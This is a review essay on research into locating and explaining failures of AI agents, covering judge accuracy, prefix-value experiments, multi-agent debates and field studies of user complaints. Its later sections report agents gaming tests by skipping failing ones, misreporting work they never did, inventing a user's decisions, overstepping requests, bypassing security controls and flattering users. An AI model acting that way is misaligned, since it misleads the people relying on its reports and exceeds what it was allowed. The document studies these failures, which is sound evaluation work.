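The 30.5% is an average of two very different figures. After a first mistake, agents solved 72% of the software tasks but only 19% of the terminal tasks, and terminal runs make up about three quarters of the runs with a mistake. With equal numbers of each, the average would have been about 45%. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference between software and terminal tasks to feedback, since tests show whether a repair worked and terminal tasks rarely offer anything as clear. Whether the agent notices its mistake seems to matter little. On terminal tasks, agents that noticed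 a mistake recovered 18% of the time, compared with 16% for those that didn't, and on software tasks there was no difference.

The published percentages also allow a rough comparison with runs in which the annotators found no mistake.

| | Solved after a first mistake | Solved with no mistake found |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 72% | about 77% |
| Terminal | 19% | about 51% |

On software tasks, a first mistake made hardly any difference to the result. The annotators may often have marked poor first attempts that the tests soon exposed, which are a normal part of programming. On terminal tasks the difference was large, but difficult tasks probably cause both more mistakes and more failures.

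Mistakes also tend to come one after another. In software runs, 3.0% of the steps after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of the steps after a wrong one. In terminal runs, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Rahman and colleagues infer that errors spread from step to step. This surely happens in many runs, but a mixture of good and bad runs could produce the same numbers even if one error didn't cause the next.

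Suppose that in 90 runs each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, that in 10 runs of the same length each step has a 60% chance, and that no step affects any other. Pooling all 100 runs gives

P(wrong after wrong) = (0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.6²) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.6) ≈ 52%

P(wrong after correct) = (0.9 × 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.4) ≈ 3.5%

The ratio is about 15, even though no error in this example causes another. Comparing steps within the same run would show how much of the real ratio is due to earlier errors causing later ones.

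### How the ranking of causes changes

The last column of this table leaves out downstream mistakes, which include most of the faulty actions. It is calculated from the counts that Rahman and colleagues publish.

| Family | Share of all mistakes | Part of the family that is root mistakes | Share of all root mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty actions | 45.1% | 35% | 35% |
| Planning | 24.0% | 46% | 24% |
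| Reasoning | 10.8% | 69% | 16% |
| Tools and environment | 6.9% | 75% | 11% |
| Self-assessment | 4.3% | 19% | 2% |
| Five smaller families | 9.0% | 57% | 11% |

The four largest families stay in the same order. The share of faulty actions falls by about ten percentage points, below the combined share of planning and reasoning (41%), but faulty actions are still the largest single family of root mistakes. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's summary that "what fails most is not what causes failure".

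The summary fits better when only the first mistake in each run counts. Planning and reasoning account for 46% of first mistakes and faulty actions for 24%. The two rankings differ because a run can have several root mistakes, and the average in these data is about three. An agent that has chosen a hopeless strategy can still mistype a command for unrelated reasons, and the judge will label that a root mistake too, even though the run would probably have failed anyway.

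A developer who goes by total counts would start with invalid and repeated commands, while one who goes by first mistakes would work on how the agent plans and what it assumes before acting. First mistakes are the better guide to where runs go wrong, but they don't show how many failed runs would succeed after a fix, since an agent that avoids its first mistake may make another a few steps later.

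### How well models find the first mistake

Rahman and colleagues gave six models the TRAVERSE traces that contain a mistake and counted how often each model named the exact step the annotators had chosen.

| Judge | Software | Terminal | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 29.9% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 32.3% | 63.2% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 22.7% | 52.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 27.7% | 36.8% |
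| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 32.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 24.6% | 39.5% |

The science column covers only 38 runs, and their median length is under ten steps, compared with 23 for software and 24 for terminal tasks. An approximate location is often good enough for debugging, and GPT-5.5 came within three steps of the annotated mistake in about half of the software and terminal runs.

Some of the low scores may come from the instructions. The prompt defines an error as something that "directly contributes to a wrong outcome or prevents the task from being solved". In the larger collection, agents still solved most of the software tasks in which they made a mistake. A judge that follows the prompt closely could reasonably report no error in those runs. Claude Opus 4.6 reported an error in only 31.7% of the software runs that contained one, so it could not have located the error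 in more than that share. When it did report one, it named the right step about 23% of the time, not far below GPT-5.5's 27%.

Rahman and colleagues also conclude that detecting a mistake in a run is much easier than locating it. Their evidence is the best judge's F1 score, a combination of precision and recall, which reached 69.9% on software runs and 88.2% on terminal runs. But a judge that flagged every run would score almost as well, at 67.5% and 85.7%, because 51% of the software runs and 75% of the terminal runs in the benchmark contain a mistake.

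Accuracy also depends on how the judge is asked to read the trace. The six judges saw a whole trace at once and answered with one step number. *RECAST* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, both on whole traces and step by step. Going step by step raised its accuracy from 27% to 32% on the larger part of Who&When, and from 15% to 29% on traces from a similar system in another dataset.

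*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gain on *TRAIL*. The team works for Deepchecks, which sells evaluation software. When GPT-5.4 read whole software traces, only 7% of the errors it reported were in places where the annotators had marked one. The share rose to 86% when the team's system had GPT-5.4 judge each model call and tool call separately.

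That comparison probably exaggerates how much better the model understood the traces. The score ignores errors that the judge misses. A model that reads a whole trace must also copy a long identifier for each error, while one that sees a single call can't name the wrong place. Across *TRAIL*, 29% of the recorded calls contain an error, so 7% is worse than picking calls at random, which suggests trouble with the identifiers. Still, both results cast doubt on Rahman and colleagues' conclusion that frontier models lack the ability to locate failures. Their test shows that the models locate failures poorly when they have to answer for a whole trace at once.

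### Scout

Rahman and colleagues then trained a small model, Scout, for this one task. Scout has 4 billion parameters, is based on an open Qwen model, and marks every step of a trace as correct or incorrect. To make training examples, they gave Gemini 3 Flash the traces with the correct labels, had it write out the reasoning for each step, and discarded any text whose verdicts didn't match the labels. They trained Scout to imitate this reasoning on 1,904 traces. They then trained it further on the same traces with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates several answers and training favours those that earn a higher reward.

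The reward needs care because most steps are correct. If R_c is the share of correct steps that Scout leaves alone and R_i the share of incorrect steps that it catches, the obvious reward is their average. But a model that marks every step as correct has R_c = 1 and R_i = 0, which gives it 0.5 for finding nothing. For runs with a mistake, the team therefore multiplied the two:

reward = 0.7 × R_c × R_i + 0.3 × (1 if the verdict on the whole run is right, otherwise 0)

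In a run with 18 correct and 2 incorrect steps, marking every step as correct now scores zero. Catching one of the two mistakes while wrongly flagging two correct steps scores 0.7 × 0.89 × 0.5 + 0.3, or about 0.61.

On 258 traces kept out of training, Scout located first mistakes more accurately than the much larger judges. It also did better on the science traces, a field absent from its training data. The comparison favours Scout in two ways. Scout had learned from nearly two thousand examples what these annotators count as a mistake, while the judges were given only a short definition. Scout also assesses every step, while the judges had to return a single number. Showing the judges a few labelled traces and asking them about each step would make the comparison fairer.

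The team also used Scout to choose among several attempts at the same task. The table shows how often the chosen attempt was successful.

| Who chose the attempt | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Scout | 90.2% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.9% | 77.4% |
| Nobody (one attempt by Claude Opus 4.6) | 81.8% | 75.6% |

On the science tasks, choosing with Scout raised success from 50.1% to 53.2%. These are useful gains from a cheap model, but they rest on few tasks. Scout's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 2.0 is about five of 89 tasks, and its lead over Gemini 3 Flash on the software tasks is three of 500. Most of Scout's training traces were from terminal tasks, and if some were attempts at the same 89, Scout may have learned something about the tasks themselves. The choice also depends only on Scout's estimate of how likely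 each attempt is to be correct. The table is therefore evidence that Scout can tell good runs from bad ones, which it could do without identifying where the bad ones went wrong.

### Labels made by vote

Training a model like Scout takes thousands of labelled traces, so some researchers use language models to label them. Jin and colleagues collected 1,496 failed runs from two multi-agent systems and used GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to identify the step that caused each failure. All three models gave the same answer for 766 runs, and two of the three did for another 346. The shared answer became the label. People reviewed the remaining 384 runs.

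The finished labels don't show whether all three models agreed or only two. Some unanimous votes may also have come from fewer than three models, since Jin and colleagues counted only valid answers. Every run received exactly one root cause, but in Rahman and colleagues' data, 43% of failed runs had no identifiable first mistake. If Jin and colleagues' runs are similar, many of their labels give a single precise cause for a diffuse failure.

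Unanimity is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the models can share a mistake. Who&When contains human-labelled runs of the same two systems. In Qi and colleagues' test on it, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the human-labelled step in 47% of one system's runs and 28% of the other's. At those rates, it would match the human label on about 37% of the runs that Jin and colleagues collected, but all three models agreed on 51%. Even if the other two models agreed with Claude every time it matched, more than a quarter of the unanimous labels would differ from what people would have chosen. That share could be lower if the newer runs are easier to read, or higher if the other models disagreed with Claude on some runs where it matched.

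The labels are still good enough to learn from. Jin and colleagues used them to train a small network, ReCast, that scores each step from the internal activations of a language model reading the trace. ReCast found the human-labelled step in 45% and 33% of the runs in the two parts of Who&When, compared with 40% and 24% for the next-best method. These scores don't directly measure the accuracy of the labels ReCast learned from. People would have to read a random sample of the 766 runs on which the three models agreed to estimate how often the models were wrong together, but the manual review covered only runs without a majority.

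## Experiments that test whether a labelled cause is the real cause

Someone reading a trace can see that an agent made a mistake, but not what would have happened without it. Some mistakes, like the repeated command in the invented revenue run, make no difference to the result. Other behaviours look more serious but are as common in successful runs as in failed ones. Researchers need evidence about runs without a behaviour before they can call it a cause of failure.

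Researchers can compare failed runs with successful ones, which takes little work because the traces often already exist. But the two groups may differ in many ways, such as task difficulty. Researchers can also intervene by re-running the agent from a chosen step, changing what its tools return, or changing the system around the model. These experiments take more work, and each tests a slightly different claim about the cause.

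### Errors in debates that ended well

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies debates between language models. Each agent first answers a question alone. It then sees the other agents' answers and explanations and may revise its own, usually for up to five rounds. The team collected 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer after more than one round and used language models to label the errors in them.

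They also labelled 500 debates that ended correctly, without showing the labelling model the outcome or the right answer. The model still found at least one error in 91.2% of them, and 2.4 errors on average. If these debates had ended incorrectly, a reader could have blamed any of those errors.

The table shows how many debates contained each kind of error. The last two rows are narrower labels from the same taxonomy. The failed debates are the 2,277 that used the same six question sets as the successful ones.

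| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools and evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Reaching consensus | 51% | 93% |
| Recovering from mistakes | 37% | 94% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% |
| Persistent wrong framing | 8% | 60% |

Pitre and colleagues conclude that successful groups also make mistakes but recover from them. This is partly true by definition, because a group that keeps a wrong view of the question until the end will rarely give the right answer. Labelling a debate "persistent wrong framing" is therefore close to saying that it failed.

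Pitre and colleagues also used different labelling prompts for the two groups of debates. The prompt for failed debates presupposed that something had gone wrong and asked for three to eight tags, while the prompt for successful debates allowed an empty list. They therefore interpret only the large gaps between the groups.

Another set of labels in the same paper suggests that even a large gap between failed and successful debates can be misleading. To train a model that predicts errors, the team paired 152 correct debates with 152 incorrect ones on the same questions. One language model labelled all 304 without knowing the outcomes. It found premature consensus in 134, and about half of those had ended correctly. In the earlier comparison, premature consensus was 3.5 times as common in failed debates. The paired set used a different labelling model and stricter definitions, so the two results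 aren't directly comparable. But the paired comparison is fairer, because both groups had the same questions and prompt. It gives little reason to think that premature consensus causes wrong answers.

Pitre and colleagues also ran experiments that changed one feature of the debate and kept the questions the same. Letting agents retrieve documents reduced the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions that require combining facts from several sources. A reader would not have predicted this from the table, where errors in using evidence are equally common in both groups. That label covers only the misuse of evidence the agents had, so it does not capture the effect of documents they never saw.

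Adding a supervisor reduced "oscillating consensus", in which the group switches back and forth between answers, but didn't significantly reduce failures overall. Oscillation was twice as common in failed debates (28.7% against 14.4%), but it may mostly be a sign that a question is hard rather than a cause of failure.

### Measuring the chance of success at each step

A more direct test is to return to a point in a failed run and let the agent continue from there many times. The continuations can differ because language models choose their words partly at random. The share that succeeds estimates the agent's chance of success from that point. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* calls this chance the prefix value, because it depends on the part of the run that has already happened.

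Suppose researchers let the invented revenue agent continue ten times from each point in its run, always with the steps it has left.

| Point in the run | Successful continuations | Chance of success | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 of 10 | 80% | |
| After step 1 | 8 of 10 | 80% | 0 |
| After step 2 | 7 of 10 | 70% | 10 |
| After step 3 | 2 of 10 | 20% | 50 |
| After step 4 | 2 of 10 | 20% | 0 |
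| After step 5 | 1 of 10 | 10% | 10 |
| After step 6 | 1 of 10 | 10% | 0 |
| After step 7 | 1 of 10 | 10% | 0 |
| After step 8 | Run has failed | 0% | 10 |

The largest drop, 50 percentage points, comes at step 3, where the agent assumes the amounts are in euros. The drops add up to the 80% that the agent started with, so step 3 accounts for 62.5% of the loss. The repeated command at step 6 accounts for none of it.

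These estimates are rough. With ten continuations from each point, the drop at step 3 has a margin of error of almost 40 percentage points in either direction, which shrinks to about 20 with 32 continuations.

The actual study used a software-repair agent running on the open model Qwen3.6-27B. The agent attempted each of 150 tasks eight times. It solved 77 tasks every time and never solved 28 others, so there was little to learn from these tasks about where runs go wrong. The researchers therefore chose failed runs from the 21 tasks it had solved two to six times.

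To return to a given step, they started a fresh copy of the agent's computer and reran the recorded commands. They discarded about a quarter of the runs because the replay differed from the record, usually in what a command printed. The remaining 47 failed runs needed 15,576 continuations, or about 331 each.

In one of these runs, the agent was fixing a spacing bug in matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. At step 5 it had read the relevant code, and 9 of 32 continuations from that point succeeded. At step 6 it decided the bug must be in another part of the library and searched for that code, and none of 32 continuations from there succeeded. The search command itself was harmless, but the agent had committed to a wrong idea.

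Most runs were less clear. In 30 of the 47, no single drop made up half of the total loss. This fits with Rahman and colleagues' study, in which annotators could not find a first mistake in many failed runs.

### How the judges' choices compared

The researchers then used Rahman and colleagues' prompt to ask four OpenAI models for the first mistake in each of the 47 failed runs and ten successful ones.

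| Judge | Typical position of the chosen step | "No mistake" in a failed run | Mistake reported in a successful run | Same answer three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 23% of the way through | 1 of 47 | 8 of 10 | 15 of 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 23% | 1 of 47 | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 39% | 11 of 47 | 4 of 10 | 6 of 20 |
| o3 | 47% | 13 of 47 | 3 of 10 | 5 of 20 |

All four judges gave the same answer in only 3 of the 57 runs. The split followed how closely the models were related. The two GPT-6 models agreed on 52 runs, but neither agreed with GPT-5.5 or o3 on more than 16. A vote among these four would often just repeat the GPT-6 pair's shared answer. Part of the disagreement is also random, since GPT-5.5 and o3 usually changed their answers when asked again.

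However, a model's name doesn't always predict how it will judge. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model that the researchers tested separately, agreed with GPT-5.5 more often than with GPT-6.1 Sol.

On the failed runs, the four judges named a step 162 times. In 107 of these cases (66%), the measured chance of success did not fall at that step, and it fell by 20 points or more in only nine. In 43 of the 162 cases, the run was already almost certain to fail before the named step, so the chance of success could not fall much further. Some of these 43 are also among the 107. A human annotator may have done slightly better, with no drop at five of the ten steps the researchers tested.

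The paper's conclusion that the labels are "neither causes nor consistently symptoms" is too strong, because the method compares each step with what the agent would usually do next, not with the correct action. Suppose the revenue agent assumes euros in 19 out of 20 continuations after step 2, and always fails when it does. Its chance of success before step 3 is then at most 5%, so the assumption lowers that chance by at most five percentage points. Yet replacing it with the right assumption could save the run. A mistake that the agent nearly always makes will therefore produce only a small drop in the measured chance of success, even if it is the reason for the failure. Choosing tasks that the agent sometimes solves reduces this problem, but the method could still miss some habitual mistakes.

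The judges' instructions may also have made them less likely to label the steps with the largest drops. The prompt defines an error as a thought or action that changes something, but at 81% of the steps with the largest drop, the agent was only reading. A judge could still object to the thought behind the reading. Edits received 31% of the judges' labels, although they made up only 6% of the steps with the largest drop.

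The judges named the step with the largest drop only seven times. This is weaker evidence against them than it seems, because the researchers' own procedure found the exact step in only 28% of attempts when they simulated it on the measured curves. Stronger evidence is that few of the judges' choices coincided with any sizeable drop.

The researchers also tested whether the labels would help decide when to abandon a run and start again with the remaining steps. Restarting as soon as a fresh run was at least ten percentage points more likely to succeed than the current one would raise average success on the affected tasks from 44% to 57%. Restarting at the step a judge chose would lower average success by 3 to 8 points.

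This comparison favours the measured values because it assumes that someone using them would never interrupt a run that was going to succeed. The main problem with the GPT-6 judges was false alarms, since they would have interrupted eight of the ten successful runs. Restarting where they found a mistake would have saved 32% of the failed runs, slightly more than the 29% for the measured values. GPT-5.5 and o3 would have saved only 16% and 12%, mostly because they placed the mistake too late or found none.

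The team also ran 240 real restarts at points chosen from the measurements. Of these, 39% succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% if the agent had continued. But finding these points took hundreds of continuations per run, so a developer couldn't use the method as it stands to rescue a single failing agent.

### Giving the agent bad search results

Re-running an agent can show where its chances of success fell, but not what caused the drop. To test one possible cause, researchers can introduce it deliberately. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) kept the model, prompt and tools the same and changed only what the search tool returned. Their agents answered questions that required facts from more than one Wikipedia page. They scored the answers from 0 to 100 by how closely the words matched those of the correct answer.

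| Model | Normal search results | No results | Wrong results every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |

Both models did much worse with wrong results than with none. The wrong pages deprived them of information and also kept them from using what they already knew. GPT-4o used an average of 7.8 of its 8 steps in these runs. A judge might reasonably have labelled many of them as repeated searching or an exceeded step limit, although the actual cause was the search tool.

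Zhang and colleagues then made only the first search result wrong. For Qwen2.5-7B, that one error caused a large share of the damage. GPT-4o still performed well after one bad result, but its performance collapsed when the bad results continued. The same label, such as "trusted an unreliable source", could therefore need different fixes in different models. Checking the first result might be enough for Qwen2.5-7B, while GPT-4o would need to detect that the tool keeps failing.

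Another test makes this contrast less sharp. Qwen2.5-7B's first search returned a wrong page on a related topic, and its later searches worked normally. It scored 39.1, not far below its usual 44.8. Whether one bad result ruins a run seems to depend on what the result contains and whether better evidence follows.

This kind of experiment shows that bad tool results can cause failure, but not how many ordinary failures they cause, because few search tools return the wrong page every time. The models are also old (this version of GPT-4o dates from August 2024), and newer ones may handle bad results differently.

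### Changing ChatDev without changing the model

Cemri and colleagues tested two changes to ChatDev, the simulated software company, while keeping GPT-4o and the users' requests the same. In some runs, the chief product officer agent had ended discussions without the chief executive's agreement. Giving the chief executive the final say helped raise success by 9.4 percentage points. In the extended review process described earlier, the agents checked each program against the task's goal, and success rose by 15.6 points.

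Cemri and colleagues see these gains as support for their view that better models alone will not remove such failures. The experiment suggests that design matters, because the model stayed the same. It doesn't test whether a better model would have avoided the failures with the old design.

The gains are also small in absolute terms. On 32 tasks, 9.4 points is three more solved tasks and 15.6 points is five. Even if five tasks changed from failure to success and none changed the other way, all five changes would go in the same direction by chance about once in 16 times.

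It is also unclear which part of each change helped. Cemri and colleagues describe the smaller change both as a better definition of the agents' roles and as a new workflow. The larger change added more rounds of revision as well as a new check, and extra attempts might help even if poor checking was never the main problem. Giving ChatDev the same number of extra rounds without the check could separate the effect of the rounds from that of the check.

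### Diffused responsibility in teams of agents

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether their remedies worked for the reason they proposed. They compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same model. The task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less, but it couldn't do both. The safety score was the share of sepsis patients the program caught.

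Teams of Claude Mythos Preview scored about 59 points lower than a single agent, and teams of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 about 35 points lower. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1, the difference was 5 points or less. Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent handles its own part and none takes responsibility for the whole. They had Sonnet 4.6 read the traces and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix this.

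They then tried several remedies, with about 30 runs for each combination of model and team design. Neither peer review nor telling every programmer to take responsibility for safety closed the gap, and a group chat helped only some of the models. Appointing one programmer as safety lead, with permission to change any file, worked much better. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a document of safety requirements written by the manager.

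The message to every programmer failed, which is evidence for the diagnosis. If any reminder about safety had been enough, that message should have worked too.

The researchers used a mediation analysis to examine why the designs improved safety scores. They first estimated how much each design raised the score compared with the ordinary team, allowing for differences between models. They then repeated the estimate while holding constant whether an agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. If a design works by encouraging these behaviours, most of its advantage should disappear in the second estimate.

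| Design | Gain in safety score | Gain left after accounting for the three behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 3.9 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 points | 6.4 points |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 points | 14.4 points |
| Team with both | 31.8 points | 12.0 points |

The three behaviours account for 84% ((24.1 − 3.9) / 24.1) of the advantage for the single agent and 76% for the safety lead. Diffusion of responsibility would predict this.

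### Why a successful remedy doesn't prove the diagnosis

The safety document raised the score by 15.2 points, but the three behaviours account for only 6% of that gain. Srinivasan and colleagues think the document made the programmers more cautious in their own parts of the work. A developer who had tried only the document would have seen safety improve and might have wrongly concluded that the agents were now taking responsibility for the whole program.

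Even the safety lead's success is weaker evidence about the cause of the original problem than it seems. With Sonnet 4.6, the ordinary team scored less than one point below the single agent, so there was almost no gap to close. Adding a safety lead still raised the team's score by 15.9 points. A lead apparently makes the program safer whether or not working in a team had made it less safe.

The second programming task gives another reason for caution, because the remedy worked there too but the evidence for the diagnosis was strong only on the first task. The agents wrote a program that recommends news articles, and the safety score depended on how little misinformation it recommended. The single agent outscored the team by 12.4 points, and the combination of a lead and a document recovered 8.5 of them. But the three behaviours accounted for only 16% of this gap, and even that share could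 be due to chance.

Srinivasan and colleagues also point out a limit of the mediation analysis. They randomly assigned only the team designs, so they can say that a design caused a gain, but the testing, noticing and fixing may merely accompany a safer program. For example, a cautious initial plan might lead to both more testing and better decisions about patients. The judge also had access to each run's outcome. It had to quote evidence for every behaviour it recorded, but it could still have searched more thoroughly for attempted fixes in runs with good results.

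A more convincing test would run the complete program for the team in a random half of the runs and show the agents how many patients it missed. If diffusion of responsibility mainly keeps agents from discovering the harm, this should close much of the gap without a safety lead. If agents see the harm and still leave it to someone else, the gap should remain.

A remedy can also fail when the diagnosis is right. Zhang and colleagues added a filter that repeated each search and rejected inconsistent results. With Qwen2.5-7B, the filter caught nearly all the wrong results, but the agent's answers improved only modestly. The wrong results were certainly a cause of failure, since the researchers had inserted them. But once the filter had removed them, the agent had to answer from memory, and it often couldn't do so correctly.

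## Failures reported by people who use and build agents

Nearly all the traces discussed so far come from benchmarks. Benchmark designers choose the tasks and write the instructions in advance, a test checks the result, and nobody is there to object to how the agent reached it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers real work instead, with almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. Only 12.1% of the developers' prompts asked for new code, while 18.2% asked for help understanding existing code. Many developers corrected the agent as it worked instead of specifying everything at the start.

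A benchmark can also pass work that people would reject. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed patches that had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, they reviewed 296 AI-written patches and would have rejected about half of those that passed.

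A test of the result may also miss what else the agent did. Suppose the invented revenue agent had read line 31, converted every amount in orders.csv to euros to make the sum easier, and then written the correct total. The run would pass, but any other software that expects cents in that file would report sales a hundred times too low.

### Complaints on Reddit

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) looked for "delegation failures" in 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They defined these as cases where an agent handled a task in a way its user did not expect, for example by changing things outside the request. They excluded general complaints, service outages and cases where the agent simply could not do the task, such as failing to solve a coding problem.

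The team drafted its categories from 120 posts, 15 per community. GPT-5.1 then searched larger samples for failures that fitted none of these categories, which led the team to add six more. The final taxonomy, MANDATE, has 23 failure types in seven groups. GPT-5.1 applied it to the whole collection and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts.

| Group | Share of reported failures | Most common type |
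|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | Running on without progress (15.4%) |
| Following instructions and plans | 26.8% | Breaking an explicit instruction (13.0%) |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reporting actions it never took (10.3%) |
| Limits of authority | 15.7% | Doing work outside the request (7.5%) |
| Social conduct | 6.8% | Sounding too certain (3.6%) |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | The group has one type |
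| Meeting a target but not its purpose | 1.9% | The group has one type |

Two team members independently labelled 95 posts and reached an average κ of 0.71. They calculated κ separately for each label, which avoids the distortion that pooling causes. Against their agreed labels, the classifier had a precision of 95% and a recall of 66%. The recall figure is less informative than it looks, because the classifier had already flagged 70 of the 95 posts. The other 25 were a random sample. Only 2.7% of all posts were flagged, so a sample that size would contain less than one flagged post on average, and the number of failure posts the classifier missed altogether is unknown.

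Mittal and colleagues mainly argue that an agent can finish a task and still fail the person who assigned it. One user asked an agent to make failing tests pass, and it marked them to be skipped. Another wanted advice on a text, and the agent began rewriting it. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally (2026) found a similar problem in a controlled study of 20 students who gave an agent everyday tasks. The students regretted delegating when the agent acted without showing them a preview, even if the output was rated as successful.

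The Reddit posts show that this happens but not how often. Mittal and colleagues excluded cases where the agent simply lacked the ability from the start, so the posts can't show whether agents' conduct disappoints people more than their lack of skill. The largest group also includes many tasks that the agent never finished.

### What users remember and what they notice

Mittal and colleagues then surveyed 73 experienced users. Before showing any examples, they asked each user to recall a time when an agent had failed to meet their expectations. Only 36 described a specific delegation failure, and those failures covered 14 of the 23 types.

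Each person then read short scenarios for five failure types and said whether they had experienced anything similar. Nobody had previously recalled an agent being too flattering or apologetic, but 13 of the 16 people who read a scenario about it said they had experienced it. This type made up only 1.3% of the failures reported on Reddit. Across all 23 types, the Reddit and survey rankings were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.03 (1 would mean identical rankings).

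Some mismatch is expected because the survey recorded whether people had ever encountered a failure, not how often, and only 14 to 17 people rated each type. But the result supports Mittal and colleagues' decision to use Reddit to find types of failure rather than to estimate how common they are.

The survey participants also expected more serious failures to be harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61). If they are right, reports will be least complete for the most serious failures. For instance, five of 17 people had seen an agent bypass a security control, but the other 12 may have encountered this without noticing.

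### Bug reports and research papers

Developers who build agents describe different problems. Li and colleagues extracted 397 failures from research papers and 1,196 from GitHub, mostly from bug reports and proposed code changes. Their GitHub searches ended between May and August 2025, so these failures involve older models. The table shows some of the largest differences.

| Failure type | GitHub | Research papers |
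|---|---|---|
| An external tool or service fails | 26.3% | 2.8% |
| The agent misuses a tool | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| The input has the wrong format | 5.4% | 0% |
| The agent misinterprets what it perceives | 1.0% | 8.6% |
| The agent plans badly | 0.7% | 8.1% |

Li and colleagues warn that these figures reflect which failures are visible in each source, not how often agents fail in each way. Developers usually report problems that the project's maintainers can fix, and a crash leaves an error message while a bad plan may not. The search terms probably added to this difference, because they included "crash", "timeout" and "bug".

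After a pilot with low agreement, Li and colleagues report a κ of 0.72 for the papers and 0.81 for GitHub, but both figures compare a human annotator with a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1. Two human annotators also reached 0.72 on the papers, but only 0.65 on GitHub. The model's higher agreement on GitHub doesn't show that it labels more accurately than a person, because the first annotator may have seen labels suggested by a language model, whereas the second worked without them.

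Li and colleagues also found that 63% of the GitHub failures belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST. When they examined 50 failures individually, they judged that 39 (78%) did not fit MAST. These judgments disagreed with the classification by type in 14 of the 50 cases, so the exact share is uncertain, but MAST seems to cover only a minority of what these developers reported. One reason is that MAST describes what agents do, while Li and colleagues attributed 47.5% of the GitHub failures to causes outside the agent.

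### Sessions in which developers object

Logs of real work record the agent's actions and the user's reaction. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 coding sessions, including 5,785 from an earlier release of SWE-chat. They counted a failure only if the developer objected to or corrected something. GPT-5.4 proposed 29,896 cases, then reviewed them and kept the 16,118 that the log supported. Two people checked 200 of these and accepted 93%.

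| What the agent did | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.3% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.6% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% |
| Used a malformed command or tool call | 2.9% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a case could have several labels. About nine in ten cases made extra work for the developer or reduced their trust but did not damage the system.

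Malformed commands are at the bottom of this list, yet faulty actions were the most common mistakes in Rahman and colleagues' benchmark traces. One explanation is that the definitions differ. Another is that an agent that issues a malformed command sees the error and tries again, so the developer has little reason to object.

As in the benchmark studies, causes were harder to label than symptoms. Two people gave exactly the same symptom labels in 79% of sampled cases but the same cause labels in 65% (raw agreement, not κ). The judge could not determine a cause from the log in over a quarter of all cases.

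Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* looked for misreporting by agents, whether or not the user complained. Its judge, Claude Opus 5, used a published rubric to compare what the agent told the user with the evidence in the trace. It found severe cases in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions it examined. In one session, a broken tool returned sixteen empty replies to questions meant for the user. The agent then invented the user's decisions and saved them in a file for other agents to follow. The 1.8% excludes milder cases, such as an agent listing a menu link as "verified working" without having seen the page.

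### Types that appear in only some sources

Benchmark traces, Reddit posts and developers' sessions all show agents breaking explicit instructions and falsely reporting success. Other types of failure appear mostly in certain sources, often because of how researchers collected or defined the failures.

| Failure | Where it mainly appears | Why other sources may lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Broken external tools and services | GitHub | The Reddit study excluded outages, and MAST has no label for them |
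| Unrequested extra work | Reddit, developers' sessions | Benchmark tests often check only the requested result |
| Flattery, or giving in to the user | Reddit | Most benchmark runs have no user |
| Wrong answers and coding errors | Benchmarks, developers' sessions | The Reddit study excluded plain inability |
| One agent withholding information from another | Multi-agent benchmarks | Users rarely read the messages between agents |

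Some of these gaps are easy to close. The *AgentRx* taxonomy, for example, has a category for tools that the agent could not reach. Benchmark designers can also test for unrequested work. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents incomplete instructions and measures whether they overstep them.

### Unknown numbers of successful runs

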